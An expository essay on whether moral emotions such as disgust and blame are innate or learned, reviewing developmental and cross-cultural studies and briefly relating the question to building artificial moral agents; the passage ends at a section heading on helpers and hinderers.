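# Are Moral Emotions Innate or Learned? Disgust, Blame and Machine Ethics

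## What moral emotions are and what "innate" means

Moral emotions are feelings such as anger at a cheat, disgust at a betrayal or guilt over a broken promise. People often feel them about events that do them no harm. Psychologists and philosophers have long disagreed about where these emotions come from. Moral nativists hold that people are born with psychological capacities specific to morality, while their opponents hold that people build morality out of capacities they would have anyway.

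A woman on a station platform sees a man slip a phone out of a stranger's coat pocket. She feels angry, judges that the man has done wrong and is to blame, and wants to do something, such as shout or grab his sleeve. The feeling, the judgment and the urge usually occur together, but they don't always. If the man turns out to be the stranger's brother playing a joke, she drops the judgment at once, though her heart may pound for another minute. If this is the fifth theft she has seen this month, she may judge that he is to blame without feeling any anger. She may also have all three reactions and still keep quiet because the man is large.

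### Haidt's definition

In *The Moral Emotions*, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt (2003) set out to classify reactions like this woman's anger. He notes that emotions presumably evolved because quick reactions helped the individual who had them, yet people spend a good part of their emotional lives reacting to events that do not affect them. He calls an emotion moral to the extent that it has two features. The first is a disinterested elicitor, a trigger in which the person has no personal stake. Fear mostly requires a threat to oneself or to someone one identifies with, whereas a newspaper report about strangers is enough to cause anger. The second is a prosocial action tendency, meaning that the emotion makes people more inclined to benefit others or uphold the social order, even if they do not act on it.

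"Prosocial" here covers harsh emotions as well as kind ones. Haidt and a colleague, John Sabini, showed people film clips of injustices and asked them to rate alternative endings. Viewers were unsatisfied when the victim accepted the loss and forgave the wrongdoer. They preferred the wrongdoer to suffer, to know why, and if possible to suffer in public. Haidt counts the wish for such an ending as part of moral life because it helps to enforce the social order, and he says the same of emotions that lead people to shame and ostracise others.

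Both features come in degrees, so no sharp line separates the moral emotions from other emotions. Haidt plots emotions on a graph with one feature on each axis and puts compassion, anger, guilt and elevation (the warm, uplifted feeling people get from witnessing great kindness) in the most moral corner. He calls the placements highly speculative. They also describe each emotion at its best. Anger at a stranger's loss belongs in the most moral corner, but a violent rage caused by sexual frustration belongs in the opposite one.

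Guilt fits the definition awkwardly because it is nearly always about one's own conduct, which is hardly a disinterested matter. Haidt answers with a second test based on *Homo economicus*, an imaginary, perfectly selfish person who cooperates only when she expects to gain. Under this test, the moral emotions are those that human beings feel and she would not. She would refrain from theft if she expected punishment, but she would feel no guilt over a harm that only she knew about. Guilt passes this test, but so does love, which Haidt hesitates to count as a moral emotion, so his two tests do not pick out quite the same emotions.

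He sorts the main ones into four families: emotions that condemn others, self-conscious emotions, emotions at others' suffering and emotions that praise others.

| Family | Emotion | Typical elicitor | What it inclines people to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-condemning | Contempt | Someone who falls short of the position or prestige they claim | Treat the person with less warmth and respect |
| | Anger | An unjustified injury or insult, to oneself or to others | Get back at the offender, put the injustice right |
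| | Disgust | Physical contaminants; people who degrade themselves | Avoid, expel, wash |
| Self-conscious | Shame | A defect in one's own character | Hide or withdraw |
| | Embarrassment | A breach of convention, a botched appearance before others | Withdraw a little, save face |
| | Guilt | Harm one has done, above all to someone close | Confess, apologise, make amends |
| Other-suffering | Compassion | Another's suffering | Help or comfort |
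| Other-praising | Gratitude | A good deed done for oneself | Thank and repay |
| | Elevation | Another's kindness, loyalty or self-sacrifice | Become a better person, help others |

Haidt thinks all four families exist in every culture, but he offers the list as a Western researcher's best guess about his own culture. Most Asian cultures, for instance, do not have separate words for shame and embarrassment. He regards the moral emotions as products of both evolution and local culture, so a choice between "innate" and "learned" seems too simple.

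Haidt also separates the moral emotions from simpler ones. Rats, dogs and toddlers get angry when something blocks their goals, but he does not count that as moral anger. Adults report a different kind of anger. When the psychologist Stanley Hall questioned more than 2,000 people about anger in the 1890s, even their stories of frustration generally included the thought that somebody had acted without justification. So a baby's fury at losing a toy shows that some form of anger comes early, but it doesn't show where anger at injustice comes from.

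### Prinz's narrower requirement

People follow norms about nearly everything, including which way to face in a lift. In *Is Morality Innate?*, the philosopher Jesse Prinz argues that moral norms are the ones that rest on two kinds of blaming emotion together. Anger, contempt, disgust, resentment and indignation are directed at other people, while guilt and shame are directed at oneself. On his view, a person has a moral attitude towards an act only if she is disposed to feel self-blame when she does it and to feel blame towards others when they do. Prinz calls this disposition a moral sentiment.

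His example is a friend who accidentally cuts her finger open. The sight may well disgust an onlooker, but the onlooker would not feel guilty or ashamed about having the same accident. So even strong disgust here is not a condemnation of the friend, and it does not support a rule against cutting one's finger.

Suppose the woman on the station platform is angry at the thief but would happily pocket an unguarded phone herself, without feeling guilty. By Haidt's test her anger is still a moral emotion, since somebody else's loss set it off and it inclines her to intervene. By Prinz's test she has no moral attitude towards theft, because she has only half of the disposition. The two views don't quite contradict each other, since Haidt is classifying emotions and Prinz is saying what has to be in place before an emotion amounts to holding a moral rule. But the difference matters for innateness,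 because evidence that would establish an inborn moral emotion on Haidt's terms can fall well short of establishing an inborn moral sentiment on Prinz's.

Prinz adds two conditions. The emotions must extend to third parties, since moral concern shows when people are not directly involved. And in mature moral judgement, people have emotions about emotions. For example, if a man does wrong and feels no guilt, others are angry at him both for the deed and for his lack of remorse. Prinz holds that the three conditions together are sufficient for a moral attitude, and that having both self-blame and other-blame is necessary. He is inclined to think that emotions about emotions are also necessary, but his argument doesn't depend on this.

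A moral sentiment is a disposition, so a person can have one without feeling anything at the time. A judge may be calm when she sentences a burglar, yet still be disposed to feel rage if burglars robbed her neighbour and guilt if she robbed him herself. It therefore helps to distinguish the *emotions* of blame (the feelings of condemnation just listed) from the *judgement* of blame, which is the verdict that a person is responsible for a wrong. The verdict may come with or without an emotion. Prinz thinks such verdicts ultimately depend on a disposition to feel. Other philosophers disagree, and calm verdicts alone cannot settle the dispute because both sides can explain them.

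### Four senses of "innate"

"Innate" is harder to define than "moral emotions". The behavioural biologist Patrick Bateson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009), found at least six meanings of the word in scientific use. He and the philosopher Matteo Mameli later examined more than twenty candidate definitions in *Innateness and the sciences* (2006) and concluded that none is an entirely satisfactory scientific replacement for the everyday idea. Four senses matter for the moral emotions.

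The dictionary sense of "innate", present at birth, leaves out some behaviour that people call innate and includes some that is learned. Much sexual and parental behaviour appears only in adulthood, and people still call it innate. Babies also learn before they are born, so a newborn can have a reaction that is both learned and present at birth. Flavours from a pregnant woman's food reach the fluid around the fetus, and *Chemosensory continuity from prenatal to postnatal life in humans*, a systematic review, found that what mothers ate, including carrot, anise and garlic, affected how infants responded to those flavours hours, days and even months after birth. The effect did not hold for every kind of response that researchers measured.

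In one sense, a trait is innate if it *develops reliably across environments*, meaning that it emerges in every environment within some range. The human smile, for example, appears in the fifth or sixth week after birth, as Mameli and Bateson note, and social life then reshapes it a great deal. Reliable development therefore doesn't make a trait fixed, and it doesn't rule out learning either. Practically everybody comes to believe that water quenches thirst, but they learn it from drinking water.

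"Innate" can mean *organised in advance of experience*, so that some structure is in place before the child meets the relevant part of the world, and experience then revises it. Graham, Haidt and colleagues (2013), in *Moral Foundations Theory*, call this structure a "first draft" of the moral mind. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz's standard example was the male stickleback. He said that male sticklebacks attack objects that are red underneath, as rival males are, even if they have never met another male. The experiment behind this claim has not held up well, and Mameli and Bateson point to a failed replication. It is also hard to separate experience that teaches from experience that merely sustains growth. Mallard ducklings recognise the adult call of their species better if they have heard their own calls inside the egg, although those calls sound quite different from the adult one.

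"Innate" can mean *produced by a dedicated mechanism*, which is the sense Prinz uses. A psychological trait is innate in this sense if people acquire it through mechanisms that evolved for that trait, rather than for another purpose or no purpose. He allows that these mechanisms vary in flexibility. Many insect behaviours are the same whatever the circumstances. The blue-headed wrasse, a fish, has two possible states, and the largest female in a harem turns male when the male that leads it dies. A starling can learn the songs of many other species, but through a capacity that evolved for learning songs.

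Prinz contrasts these with two kinds of trait that are not innate. Pigeons can play toy pianos because the psychologist B. F. Skinner trained them with rewards, a kind of learning that can be used for almost anything. Circus fleas toss a ball to one another because their trainer has coated it with a chemical that they instinctively push away, so a mechanism that evolved to avoid noxious substances produces a game. If morality resembled the earlier insect case, we might expect robust universal rules. If it resembled the wrasse case, we might expect a fixed number of variants on the same rules. If it resembled the starling case, the rules could vary widely, but ordinary, non-moral learning could not explain how people acquire them.

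The senses of "innate" can diverge in a single case. Suppose someone eats mussels, is sick that night, and cannot bear to eat them for years. She was not born with the aversion, and the first draft of her mind contained nothing about mussels. The aversion also does not develop reliably across environments, since it took a bad mussel to produce it. Yet the psychologist Gary Marcus, in *5 myths about learning and innateness*, treats the mechanism behind such aversions as an innate adaptation for learning a very specific type of information. The aversion is therefore learned, but it has an innate basis in the dedicated-mechanism sense.

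People easily mix up these senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study in which Paul Griffiths and colleagues gave non-experts descriptions of birdsong. People were more likely to call a song innate if the environment couldn't alter it, if most birds of the species sang it, or if it served a purpose, and each feature had this effect by itself. When Joshua Knobe and Richard Samuels put similar questions to scientists, they answered much as everyone else did, though the sample was small. Knobe and Samuels also found that people were less willing to call a behaviour innate if it was morally bad than if it was good. This bias could affect judgments about whether moral emotions are innate, and Prinz suspects that moral nativism appeals to people partly because it makes our species look nobler.

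### Three questions in place of one

The question "Are moral emotions innate?" also covers three things that could have different origins: the emotion itself, with its characteristic feeling and urge to act; the things that trigger it; and its connection to moral rules, through which anger or revulsion becomes part of believing that an act is wrong for anyone, including oneself.

The woman's capacity for anger on the platform may well be something that every normal human being develops. But she had to learn what phones are, what it is to own one and which takings count as theft before the removal of a phone from a pocket could make her angry. How she came to be someone who would feel guilty for doing the same is a further question. A nativist could claim that all of this is inborn in outline, or only some of it. Haidt and Craig Joseph propose that people come prepared for certain moral domains,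 which are broad classes of concern such as suffering, hierarchy, reciprocity and purity. This proposal bears most directly on an emotion's elicitors. Prinz thinks morality is a by-product of faculties that evolved for other purposes, but he grants that it depends on biological predispositions. He can therefore accept that an emotion is inborn while denying that its tie to moral rules is inborn.

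The two camps also use "innate" in different senses. A response can be organised in advance of experience without depending on a mechanism dedicated to morality. Distress at another person's scream, for example, might have evolved as a warning of nearby danger. Showing that such a response appears early and without teaching provides good evidence that it is organised in advance of experience, but does not establish that it is moral.

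The same three questions arise for anyone who wants to build an artificial moral agent, a system that can recognise morally relevant features of a situation and act on them. A modest example would be a care robot that has to decide whether to alert the family when an old man has not moved for some hours. Because such a machine has no evolutionary history of its own, its builder must design in whatever evolution supplies in humans, obtain it through training or manage without it. The machine might in principle learn what children learn, given suitable experience or data. The answers could differ from part to part. For example, a system might learn from human examples what elicits disgust, yet have nothing that functions as the emotion does in people.

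## How disgust develops and becomes moral

Disgust is a good test case for these three questions because its triggers range from rotten meat to lying politicians, and children start reacting to them at different ages.

### From bitter tastes to contamination

Newborn babies grimace at bitter tastes and reject them. Psychologists call this reaction distaste and generally treat it as innate, but they do not count it as disgust. Distaste is a response to how a thing tastes, whereas disgust depends on what the thing is and where it has been. Paul Rozin and April Fallon defined disgust in 1987 as revulsion at the prospect of taking an offensive object into the mouth. By "offensive" they meant contaminating, so that even brief contact with the object can spoil good food. Haidt, Rozin and colleagues illustrate the difference in *Body, Psyche, and Culture* (1997). A person who dislikes a vegetable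 will still eat a potato that it touched, but Americans refuse to eat a fried cockroach for reasons other than its taste.

Core disgust, the revulsion at things like rotten meat and faeces, develops later than distaste. Haidt and colleagues note that young children put almost anything into their mouths, including faeces. They write that the full response, which includes sensitivity to contamination, appears at about 5 to 7 years of age.

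*Children's Response to Adult Disgust Elicitors* (Stevenson, Oaten and colleagues, 2010) found that disgust starts earlier. The researchers first asked 362 parents, most of them Australian, how likely their child was to be disgusted by 22 things, from strong-smelling flatulence to a politician lying on television. They then tested 96 children aged 2 to 16 with real objects. The experimenter poured ketchup over ice cream, produced a filthy sock in a plastic bag, offered two bad smells to sniff and brought out a jar of mealworms, which he called maggots. Children could look closer, touch, taste or refuse, while cameras recorded their faces. They also rated what they saw, preschoolers as "good" or "bad" and older children on a scale from "really like" to "really dislike".

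The table gives the average age, in years, of the youngest group in which Stevenson and colleagues could detect each reaction.

| Elicitors | Parents' reports | Avoidance | Disgust face | Negative rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core: ketchup on ice cream, dirty sock, bad smells | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Animal: mealworms, a glass eye | 4 | 2.5 | 6.8 | 4.5 |
| Social and moral: litter, theft from a disabled man, a Ku Klux Klan meeting, a wedding between an old woman and a young man | 7 | Not tested | Too few to analyse | 6.8 |

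The evidence in the top row is weaker than it looks. When the youngest children made disgust faces at core elicitors, they were almost always reacting to the smells, fertiliser and fermented shrimp paste, and a two-year-old who screws up her face at fertiliser may simply dislike the smell. Children that age made almost no disgust faces at the sock or the ketchup, although they rated the sock as bad and many kept away from it.

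The order of the rows partly reflects what a child has to know. Children of about 7 were neutral on average towards the photograph of the Klan, while those of about 10 disliked it. A child can find a dirty sock disgusting just by looking at it, but has to know what the Klan is to be disgusted by one of its meetings. Stevenson and colleagues suspect that this divide between concrete and abstract elicitors is more basic than the finer categories. The same shift occurs with illness. In *Age-related disgust responses to signs of disease* (2024), younger children reacted with more disgust to people who looked sick, whereas adolescents and adults also reacted to people whom the researchers had only labelled as sick.

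Rozin and Fallon argued that a full disgust response depends on understanding contamination. A child would first have to know that contact with germs causes illness and that a substance can leave invisible traces, which children begin to show they know at 4 or 5. To test this, Stevenson and colleagues told children that a potty was brand new, put each child's favourite sweet in the bottom of it and asked whether the child wanted to eat it. Of the 11 children aged 2 to 6 who understood neither idea, seven took the sweet (64%), as did 26 of the 40 children of similar age who showed some knowledge (65%). So young children can refuse a sweet from a potty without understanding germs. The test was odd, though, because a new potty is clean, and even a child who fully understood germs would have no reason to refuse. Half of the 14-year-olds ate the sweet, and the refusals probably had more to do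 with what potties are used for than with germs.

### Why the timing matters

Most researchers think that disgust evolved to keep people away from pathogens. In *Evolution, development, and the emergence of disgust* (2014), the psychologist Joshua Rottman argues that it develops too late to protect children when they most need it. Children are especially vulnerable to swallowed pathogens after weaning, from about 3 to 5 years, yet research has suggested that neither the emotion nor the ability to recognise a disgust face emerges reliably before 5. In *Kids face up to disgust surprisingly late*, Bower reports similar evidence from the psychologist James Russell, whose young participants did not understand an adult's disgust face until about 5.

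Two-year-olds' avoidance of maggots is evidence against Rottman's argument, but its strength depends on whether avoidance alone counts as disgust. Alladin, Berry and colleagues (2024) compared children's avoidance with their bodily response in *Children aged 5–13 years show adult-like disgust avoidance, but not proto-nausea*. In adults, disgusting pictures weaken the normal slow rhythm of the stomach. The researchers showed children photographs of faeces, mucus or vomit beside harmless ones and tracked their eyes. The children glanced at the disgusting picture and then looked away, much as adults do, but electrodes on their bellies detected no change in stomach rhythm when they viewed such pictures.

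Alladin and colleagues suggest that children may begin by following a parental rule ("Do NOT stick that in your mouth!") and only later come to feel sick. They also acknowledge that the pictures may have been strong enough to make children look away but too weak to affect their stomachs. The study tested no adults, so its comparison with them relies on earlier experiments. If the first explanation is right, children can act disgusted for years before they feel the full emotion. A late start would not show that disgust is learned, any more than it does for sexual behaviour, but it would give adults a long time to influence what children avoid.

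### What children pick up from adults

Adults seem to use that period. Stevenson and colleagues tested each child alone and then again with a parent, usually the mother. Parents of younger children stayed further from the disgusting objects and made more disgust faces at their child than parents of older children did. In the youngest group, mothers whose children had refused the sweet in the potty made disgust faces more than twice as often as the other mothers. This comparison is weak evidence because only five of the nineteen children had refused.

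Kaňková, Latifi and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of maternal disgust sensitivity from pregnancy until 3 years postpartum*, followed 163 Czech women from early pregnancy. Mothers who were more easily disgusted had three-year-olds who were more easily disgusted. Children with older siblings also scored higher, perhaps because they had more people to copy. But the mothers filled in both questionnaires, and those who were easily disgusted may have been readier to see disgust in their children. The resemblance could also be partly genetic. Stevenson and colleagues cite earlier work in which disgust sensitivity was only minimally heritable, which favours learning but is weak grounds for ruling out genes.

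Experiments give firmer evidence that learning can happen. In *The Effect of Disgust and Fear Modeling on Children's Disgust and Fear*, children saw unfamiliar animals alongside adult faces showing disgust or fear, and afterwards preferred to avoid those animals. But the disgust faces also made the children more afraid of the animals, and in one of the two experiments the fear faces made the animals seem more disgusting. The children may have learned that the animals were bad and should be avoided, more than they learned disgust in particular. This would explain how a toddler can learn from a disgust face years before she can say what it means, especially when the parent is also shouting and pulling her away.

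Some elicitors of disgust come from the wider culture rather than from individual parents. Haidt and colleagues describe communities in India and among the Hua of New Guinea where people think relatives share bodily fluids, so one person's pollution spreads to close family, whereas Americans worry only about what touches them directly. Haidt and colleagues also cite a review of about 50 feral children, none of whom showed any sign of disgust. The review cannot settle whether disgust is learned, because such children had usually suffered severe neglect, which could have damaged much besides disgust.

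### One emotion extended, or three emotions

Haidt, Rozin, Clark McCauley and Sumio Imada argue that people extended disgust from food to sex, corpses and crime. Core disgust protected humans, who can eat nearly anything, from eating the wrong thing. Americans also find incest, surgery, poor hygiene and dead bodies disgusting, though most of these have little to do with eating. Haidt and his colleagues think such things remind people that they are animals, and therefore mortal. They cite tears as evidence, because tears are the only body product that Americans don't find disgusting and the only one that animals don't share.

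Disgust then extends to other people. Many Americans are reluctant to wear a healthy stranger's old clothes, and washing the clothes helps only slightly. They are more reluctant to wear a murderer's clothes, and even more reluctant to wear Hitler's. In this account, disgust finally extends to racism, cruelty and betrayal. The proposed explanation is preadaptation, in which an existing system takes on a new function. Societies need to reject people and acts as well as food, and disgust already served to reject food. Its bodily experiences, such as nausea and the sense that washing removes danger, transfer easily from food to sex and from sex to social life. The account leaves open whether biological or cultural evolution extended disgust in this way.

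They also asked twenty-four students in Chicago to each describe three events that had disgusted them, and twenty in Hiroshima to do the same for the Japanese word *ken'o*. About a quarter of the answers in each city concerned core disgust, and the examples, such as cockroaches and faeces, were much the same in both. Social and moral events made up 70% of the answers in Chicago and 61% in Hiroshima, but these differed in content. The American students named senseless cruelty and racist attitudes, mostly in people they had met or heard about. The Japanese students named everyday frustrations and humiliations, and also their own failures, such as not finding their name on the list of those who had passed the entrance exam.

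The psychologist Joshua Tybur and colleagues distinguish three kinds of disgust by function, rejecting the idea of a single emotion that spread. Pathogen disgust keeps people away from infection, and according to *Disgust Processing and Potential Relationships with Behaviors in Autism* it includes what Rozin calls core, animal-reminder and interpersonal disgust. Sexual disgust steers people away from partners who would be poor reproductive choices, such as close relatives. Inbar and Pizarro explain in *Pollution and Purity in Moral and Political Judgment* that moral disgust solves a coordination problem. Condemning a wrongdoer alone is risky, and visible disgust shows bystanders who else is ready to condemn.

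On both accounts, moral disgust should develop last, because a child has to understand a wrong before reacting to it. The order in the table therefore cannot show which account is right. The accounts differ on what moral disgust should be like. If it grew out of food disgust, it should bring nausea and fear of contamination with it, and people who recoil from dirty socks should also recoil more from crimes. If the three kinds of disgust have separate functions, each can grow or fade on its own schedule.

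Some data favour separate functions. In *Age‐related differences in self‐reported disgust toward core disgust, sex‐related, and food stimuli*, 240 Dutch children aged 9 to 16 rated how disgusting they found various things, and only their disgust at sexual things fell with age. We would expect this decline if sexual disgust manages mating, although the extension account could explain it as teenagers outgrowing a taboo. The animal-reminder step is also weak. In *Cultural and biological evolutionary perspectives on disgust*, a researcher on the functional side argues that evolution is unlikely to have given an emotion the function of soothing people's terror of being animals. Haidt and colleagues object that if disgust protected health, people would find skydiving, cyanide and butter disgusting, but none of these is infectious, so the objection does not count against a theory about pathogens.

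Other data fit the extension account better. People's dislike of Hitler's sweater, even after it has been laundered, looks much like contamination applied to character. In Stevenson's experiment, parents who reacted more strongly to core elicitors had children who reacted more strongly to moral ones, though parents' reactions explained only about 4% of the variation between children, compared with 44% for age. The sexual items in the parents' survey also didn't form a separate group. Parents' ratings for mating dogs grouped with those for dead cats and cockroaches, and their ratings for a teenager marrying a pensioner grouped with those for lying politicians. However, the survey had only two sexual items, so it is a poor test of Tybur's scheme.

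Inbar and Pizarro ask both sides why disgust should have acquired a moral role at all. Anger could serve as a signal, and animals had simpler ways of rejecting things long before disgust existed. Inbar and Pizarro propose that disgust also evolved to keep people away from others who might carry disease. They therefore expect moral disgust to concentrate on acts that suggest infection, mainly those involving unusual food or sex.

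### Whether moral disgust is disgust

All this assumes that people who call a swindler disgusting feel disgust, when they may only mean that they are angry. Haidt and colleagues acknowledge that nobody vomits after a political speech. They reply that French, German, Russian, Hebrew, Chinese and Bengali, among other languages, each have a word that covers both bodily and moral offences. Four Hopi speakers, asked about the closest word in their language, associated it with feeling sick or nauseous and named both corpses and aggression as causes. This evidence shows that the usage isn't unique to English, but it could still be a metaphor that many languages share.

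Questionnaires also don't settle whether people feel disgust or anger at moral wrongs. Inbar and Pizarro describe a study in which people reported disgust at pictures of child abuse and ethnic cleansing, but those who reported more disgust also reported more anger, so they may have used the two words for one feeling. In another study, children agreed that being very mean to someone is "disgusting" and that a disgust face can go with it, but the researchers had offered them no other negative word or face. The British Academy's *Do children feel moral disgust?* describes a study in which 68 mothers discussed stories about physical and moral disgust with their children, aged 4, 6 or 8. In the preliminary findings, mothers and children did talk about disgust, but this doesn't show whether a child who uses the word feels disgust or anger.

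The bottom row of the table has the same weakness. Parents said that wrongdoing would disgust their seven-year-olds, but the laboratory measured only whether children thought such things were bad or disliked them. In one item, children judged whether it would be worse to steal from a disabled man or from another man, which they could do without feeling disgust. Even the parents made hardly any disgusted faces at the moral items. The figure of seven years is therefore better evidence of when children disapprove of wrongdoing than of when it disgusts them.

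The best evidence for real moral disgust comes from an experiment by Hanah Chapman and colleagues, published in 2009 as *In Bad Taste*. It measured facial expressions, which are harder than words to explain as a figure of speech, by recording the muscle that raises the upper lip and wrinkles the nose. This muscle became active when people drank unpleasant liquids and when they looked at pictures of contaminants. The participants then played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other either accepts or refuses, in which case both get nothing. The proposer was secretly a computer that sometimes offered $1 and kept $9. Inbar and Pizarro report that both the players' faces and their own descriptions indicated disgust at very unfair offers, and that the more disgusted players were more likely to refuse. In a later study, the same muscle became active when people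 read about someone cheating at cards.

Inbar and Pizarro acknowledge that these results are a problem for their own theory, because a low offer is not dirty. They can only speculate that people treat cheats like unfamiliar outsiders and want to keep their distance. They also point out that there were only two such studies. A wrinkled nose is also only one part of disgust. It would have been stronger evidence for the extension account if players had refused to touch banknotes from the person who cheated them, and Tybur's account would have gained support if players had wrinkled their noses mainly in front of an audience. Inbar and Pizarro note that experiments that expose people to a bad smell before they judge a crime cannot help here. Those experiments test how disgust affects judgement, not whether wrongdoing causes disgust.

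Brain scans have been less helpful than hoped. In one well-known study, similar regions responded to physically disgusting statements and to statements meant to provoke moral indignation. But one of the "indignation" statements described the reader's mother finding a dead cockroach on the soap in a restaurant, so physical disgust may explain some of the overlap.

### The chicken and the dog

People can feel real disgust at an act without thinking it wrong. Most people find it disgusting to pick one's nose in private, but few think it immoral. In *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (1993), Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias tried to find out when disgust and condemnation go together. They wrote stories about acts that offend but hurt nobody. In one, a man buys a dead chicken at the supermarket, has sex with it, then cooks it and eats it. In another, a family eats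 its dog after a car kills it. Other stories were about disrespect, including one in which a woman cuts up an old flag and cleans her bathroom with it.

Interviewers presented the stories to 360 adults and children of high and low social status in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities, Recife and Porto Alegre. They asked whether the act was wrong, whether it harmed anyone and whether seeing it would bother the participant. They also asked whether somebody should stop or punish the person, and whether the act would be acceptable in a country where it was the custom. These last questions matter because a person who merely finds an act revolting, or contrary to local manners, has no reason to condemn it everywhere.

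Students at elite universities mostly treated the acts as matters of convention or personal preference, while most other participants, especially in Brazil, treated them as moral wrongs. Responses differed more by social class than by city, so well-off Brazilians resembled well-off Americans more than they resembled poorer Brazilians. Among the people who moralised, being bothered by an act predicted condemnation better than thinking it harmful did.

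People in one part of Philadelphia can therefore see what a man does with a chicken as his own business, while people a few miles away see it as a wrong that should be punished. It is hard to see how an inborn link from disgust to moral rules could produce that pattern by itself, though an inborn tendency that education can suppress would fit it. The study did not measure disgust directly. It measured whether people were bothered, which is a vaguer reaction, and the students may have condemned less partly because they felt less disgust. People can find something disgusting without condemning it, as with nose-picking, but we cannot tell from the 1993 results how much of the difference between groups comes from the feeling and how much from how people interpret it.

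### Emotion, elicitors and moral rules

The case that disgust is inborn is fairly strong. Newborns show distaste, and core disgust seems to develop in nearly everyone, with much the same triggers in Chicago as in Hiroshima. Its function is less certain. Rottman and Young (2014) doubt that an explanation as simple as pathogen avoidance accounts for disgust, and Emotion Researcher's *On The Origin of Disgust* cautions that such evolutionary explanations require a genetic basis, which researchers nearly always have to infer. If either leading account is right, core disgust evolved to deal with food or disease, so it is not moral equipment in Prinz's sense, which requires a dedicated mechanism. Tybur's moral disgust would qualify if it exists as he describes it.

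Children mostly learn what to find disgusting, though they are probably predisposed to learn some disgusts more easily than others. They may, for example, come to find faeces disgusting more readily than bread, but the experiments on parents and novel animals don't test that comparison. No developmental evidence suggests that people are born with disgust at any particular moral wrong.

The tie to moral rules looks the most cultural of the three. Class and country affect whether people condemn a disgusting act, and culture also seems to influence whom they feel moral disgust towards. The Chicago students were disgusted almost entirely by other people, whereas some of the Hiroshima students felt *ken'o* at themselves. This difference bears on Prinz's account, in which a moral sentiment requires blame towards oneself as well as others.

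## How blame develops

Some of the Hiroshima students felt *ken'o* toward themselves, and blame can also be directed at oneself, as guilt, or at others, as anger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) includes beliefs, expectations and sanctions, as well as emotions, among the responses involved. Judging that a particular person is responsible takes some reasoning. A child can recoil from a dirty sock while knowing very little, but to blame her brother for breaking something, she has to know what he did and whether he meant it.

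### From a broken cup to a verdict

*A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) sets out a "path model" of the questions people settle when judging blame. Each answer determines which question comes next.

Suppose a father finds his favourite cup in pieces and tries to work out who or what broke it. If a shelf bracket gave way, he may be angry or sad, but he has nobody to blame. If his son Tom broke the cup, the father considers whether Tom meant to.

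Suppose Tom has broken a cup and his father wants to know why. If Tom threw it at the wall because he had just lost a game, his father blames him fully. If Tom knocked it out of his little sister's hand because there was bleach in it, his father hardly blames him at all, although Tom acted just as deliberately.

If Tom broke the cup without meaning to, his father asks whether Tom should have prevented it and whether he could have. If Tom was carrying six cups in one hand after being told to use a tray, he is to blame, because he had a duty to be careful and could easily have met it. If he was carrying the cup properly when his sister flung the door open into his elbow, he had the same duty but couldn't have prevented the accident, so his father lets him off. A guest who saw the cup near the edge of the table could have moved it, but she had little obligation to do so, so few people would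 blame her.

The father need not go through these questions consciously. Malle and colleagues allow any step to be quick and automatic or slow and deliberate, and *Moral judgment as information processing*, a review of such models, describes the first step as typically intuitive. But the father does need to be able to give his grounds afterwards. Because blame can do a person real damage, other people expect the blamer to justify it, a requirement that Malle and colleagues call warrant. People can't easily say that a man deserves blame without giving reasons, though they can say that an act is "just wrong" and that they can't explain why.

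This requirement helps distinguish blame from a judgement that an act is wrong. Malle and colleagues cite a woman in one of Haidt's studies who objected morally to sex between men but said she did not blame the men. They also classify responses to harmless but offensive acts, such as eating the family dog, as judgements of wrongness. Findings about such acts are therefore weaker evidence about blame than they seem.

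Anger also differs from blame in that people can get angry at the weather or a headache, and can be angry with someone without knowing why. The father in the kitchen may be furious before he knows that anyone broke the cup.

Blame probably doesn't follow this sequence so neatly. In *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, a reply to the theory, Spellman argues that blame may be a repeated process that runs in both directions and depends on imagining how things could have gone differently. A father who is already annoyed with Tom may find it easier to imagine him putting the cup down safely, and so conclude that Tom could have prevented the accident. Malle and colleagues accept that emotion and motive can affect blame, so the disagreement is partly about how often people follow the sequence in order.

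The concepts involved in blame matter more to the question of innateness than their order does. Blaming someone requires the ideas of cause, intention, reason, duty and ability. Malle and colleagues hold that people already use these concepts to understand behaviour in general. A child needs the idea of intention to understand why her mother is putting on a coat long before she needs it to excuse her brother. If this is right, much of blame is not specific to morality, and a nativist would have to look for the moral part elsewhere, perhaps in the emotions or in the readiness to apply these concepts to wrongs.

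### Outcome and intention

In the path model, whether people see an act as intentional determines which questions they consider next. The psychologist Fiery Cushman gives the outcome a more independent role. In *Crime and Punishment* (2008), he gave adults short stories that varied what a person wanted, what she believed and whether she caused harm. He proposed that people use two processes. In one, they start from a harmful outcome and trace it back to whoever caused it. In the other, they start from an action and consider what the person had in mind. People relied mainly on the second process to judge wrongness, but on both to judge blame and deserved punishment.

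The two processes can lead to different judgments. If Tom and his cousin are equally careless carrying cups but only Tom drops one, Cushman's account predicts that people will think the boys' behavior was equally wrong but blame Tom more. If Tom throws a cup at his sister and misses, his bad intention makes the act wrong, but people think he deserves less punishment because she wasn't hurt.

In his classic study *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932), Jean Piaget told children about two boys. One opened a door, not knowing there was a tray behind it, and smashed fifteen cups. The other broke a single cup while climbing up to get some jam without his mother knowing. Younger children often said that the first boy was naughtier because he had broken more. Older children usually paid more attention to what the boys had been trying to do. The comparison is a poor test, though, because the boys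 did very different amounts of damage and neither meant to break anything.

Cushman, Rachel Sheketoff, Sophie Wharton and Susan Carey separated intention from outcome more cleanly in *The Development of Intent-Based Moral Judgment* (2013). They asked children aged 4 to 8 about accidental harms and failed attempts to do harm. Older children relied more on intention, first in judging who was naughty and later in judging who should be punished. The researchers took this order as evidence that children reorganise their moral concepts, since a general improvement in memory or in understanding other minds should have affected both kinds of judgement at once. But children could also have learned that adults punish breakages whatever the excuse, which would delay the change in their judgements about punishment.

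More recent evidence suggests that intention matters earlier. The children in *Preschoolers Focus on Others' Intentions When Forming Sociomoral Judgments* watched puppet shows, and their judgements about niceness and punishment generally followed the puppets' intentions. So Piaget's younger children may have understood intention but been swayed by the fifteen broken cups. If so, part of what changes with age is how much weight children give to an innocent intention when the damage is large and visible.

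### Helpers and hinderers

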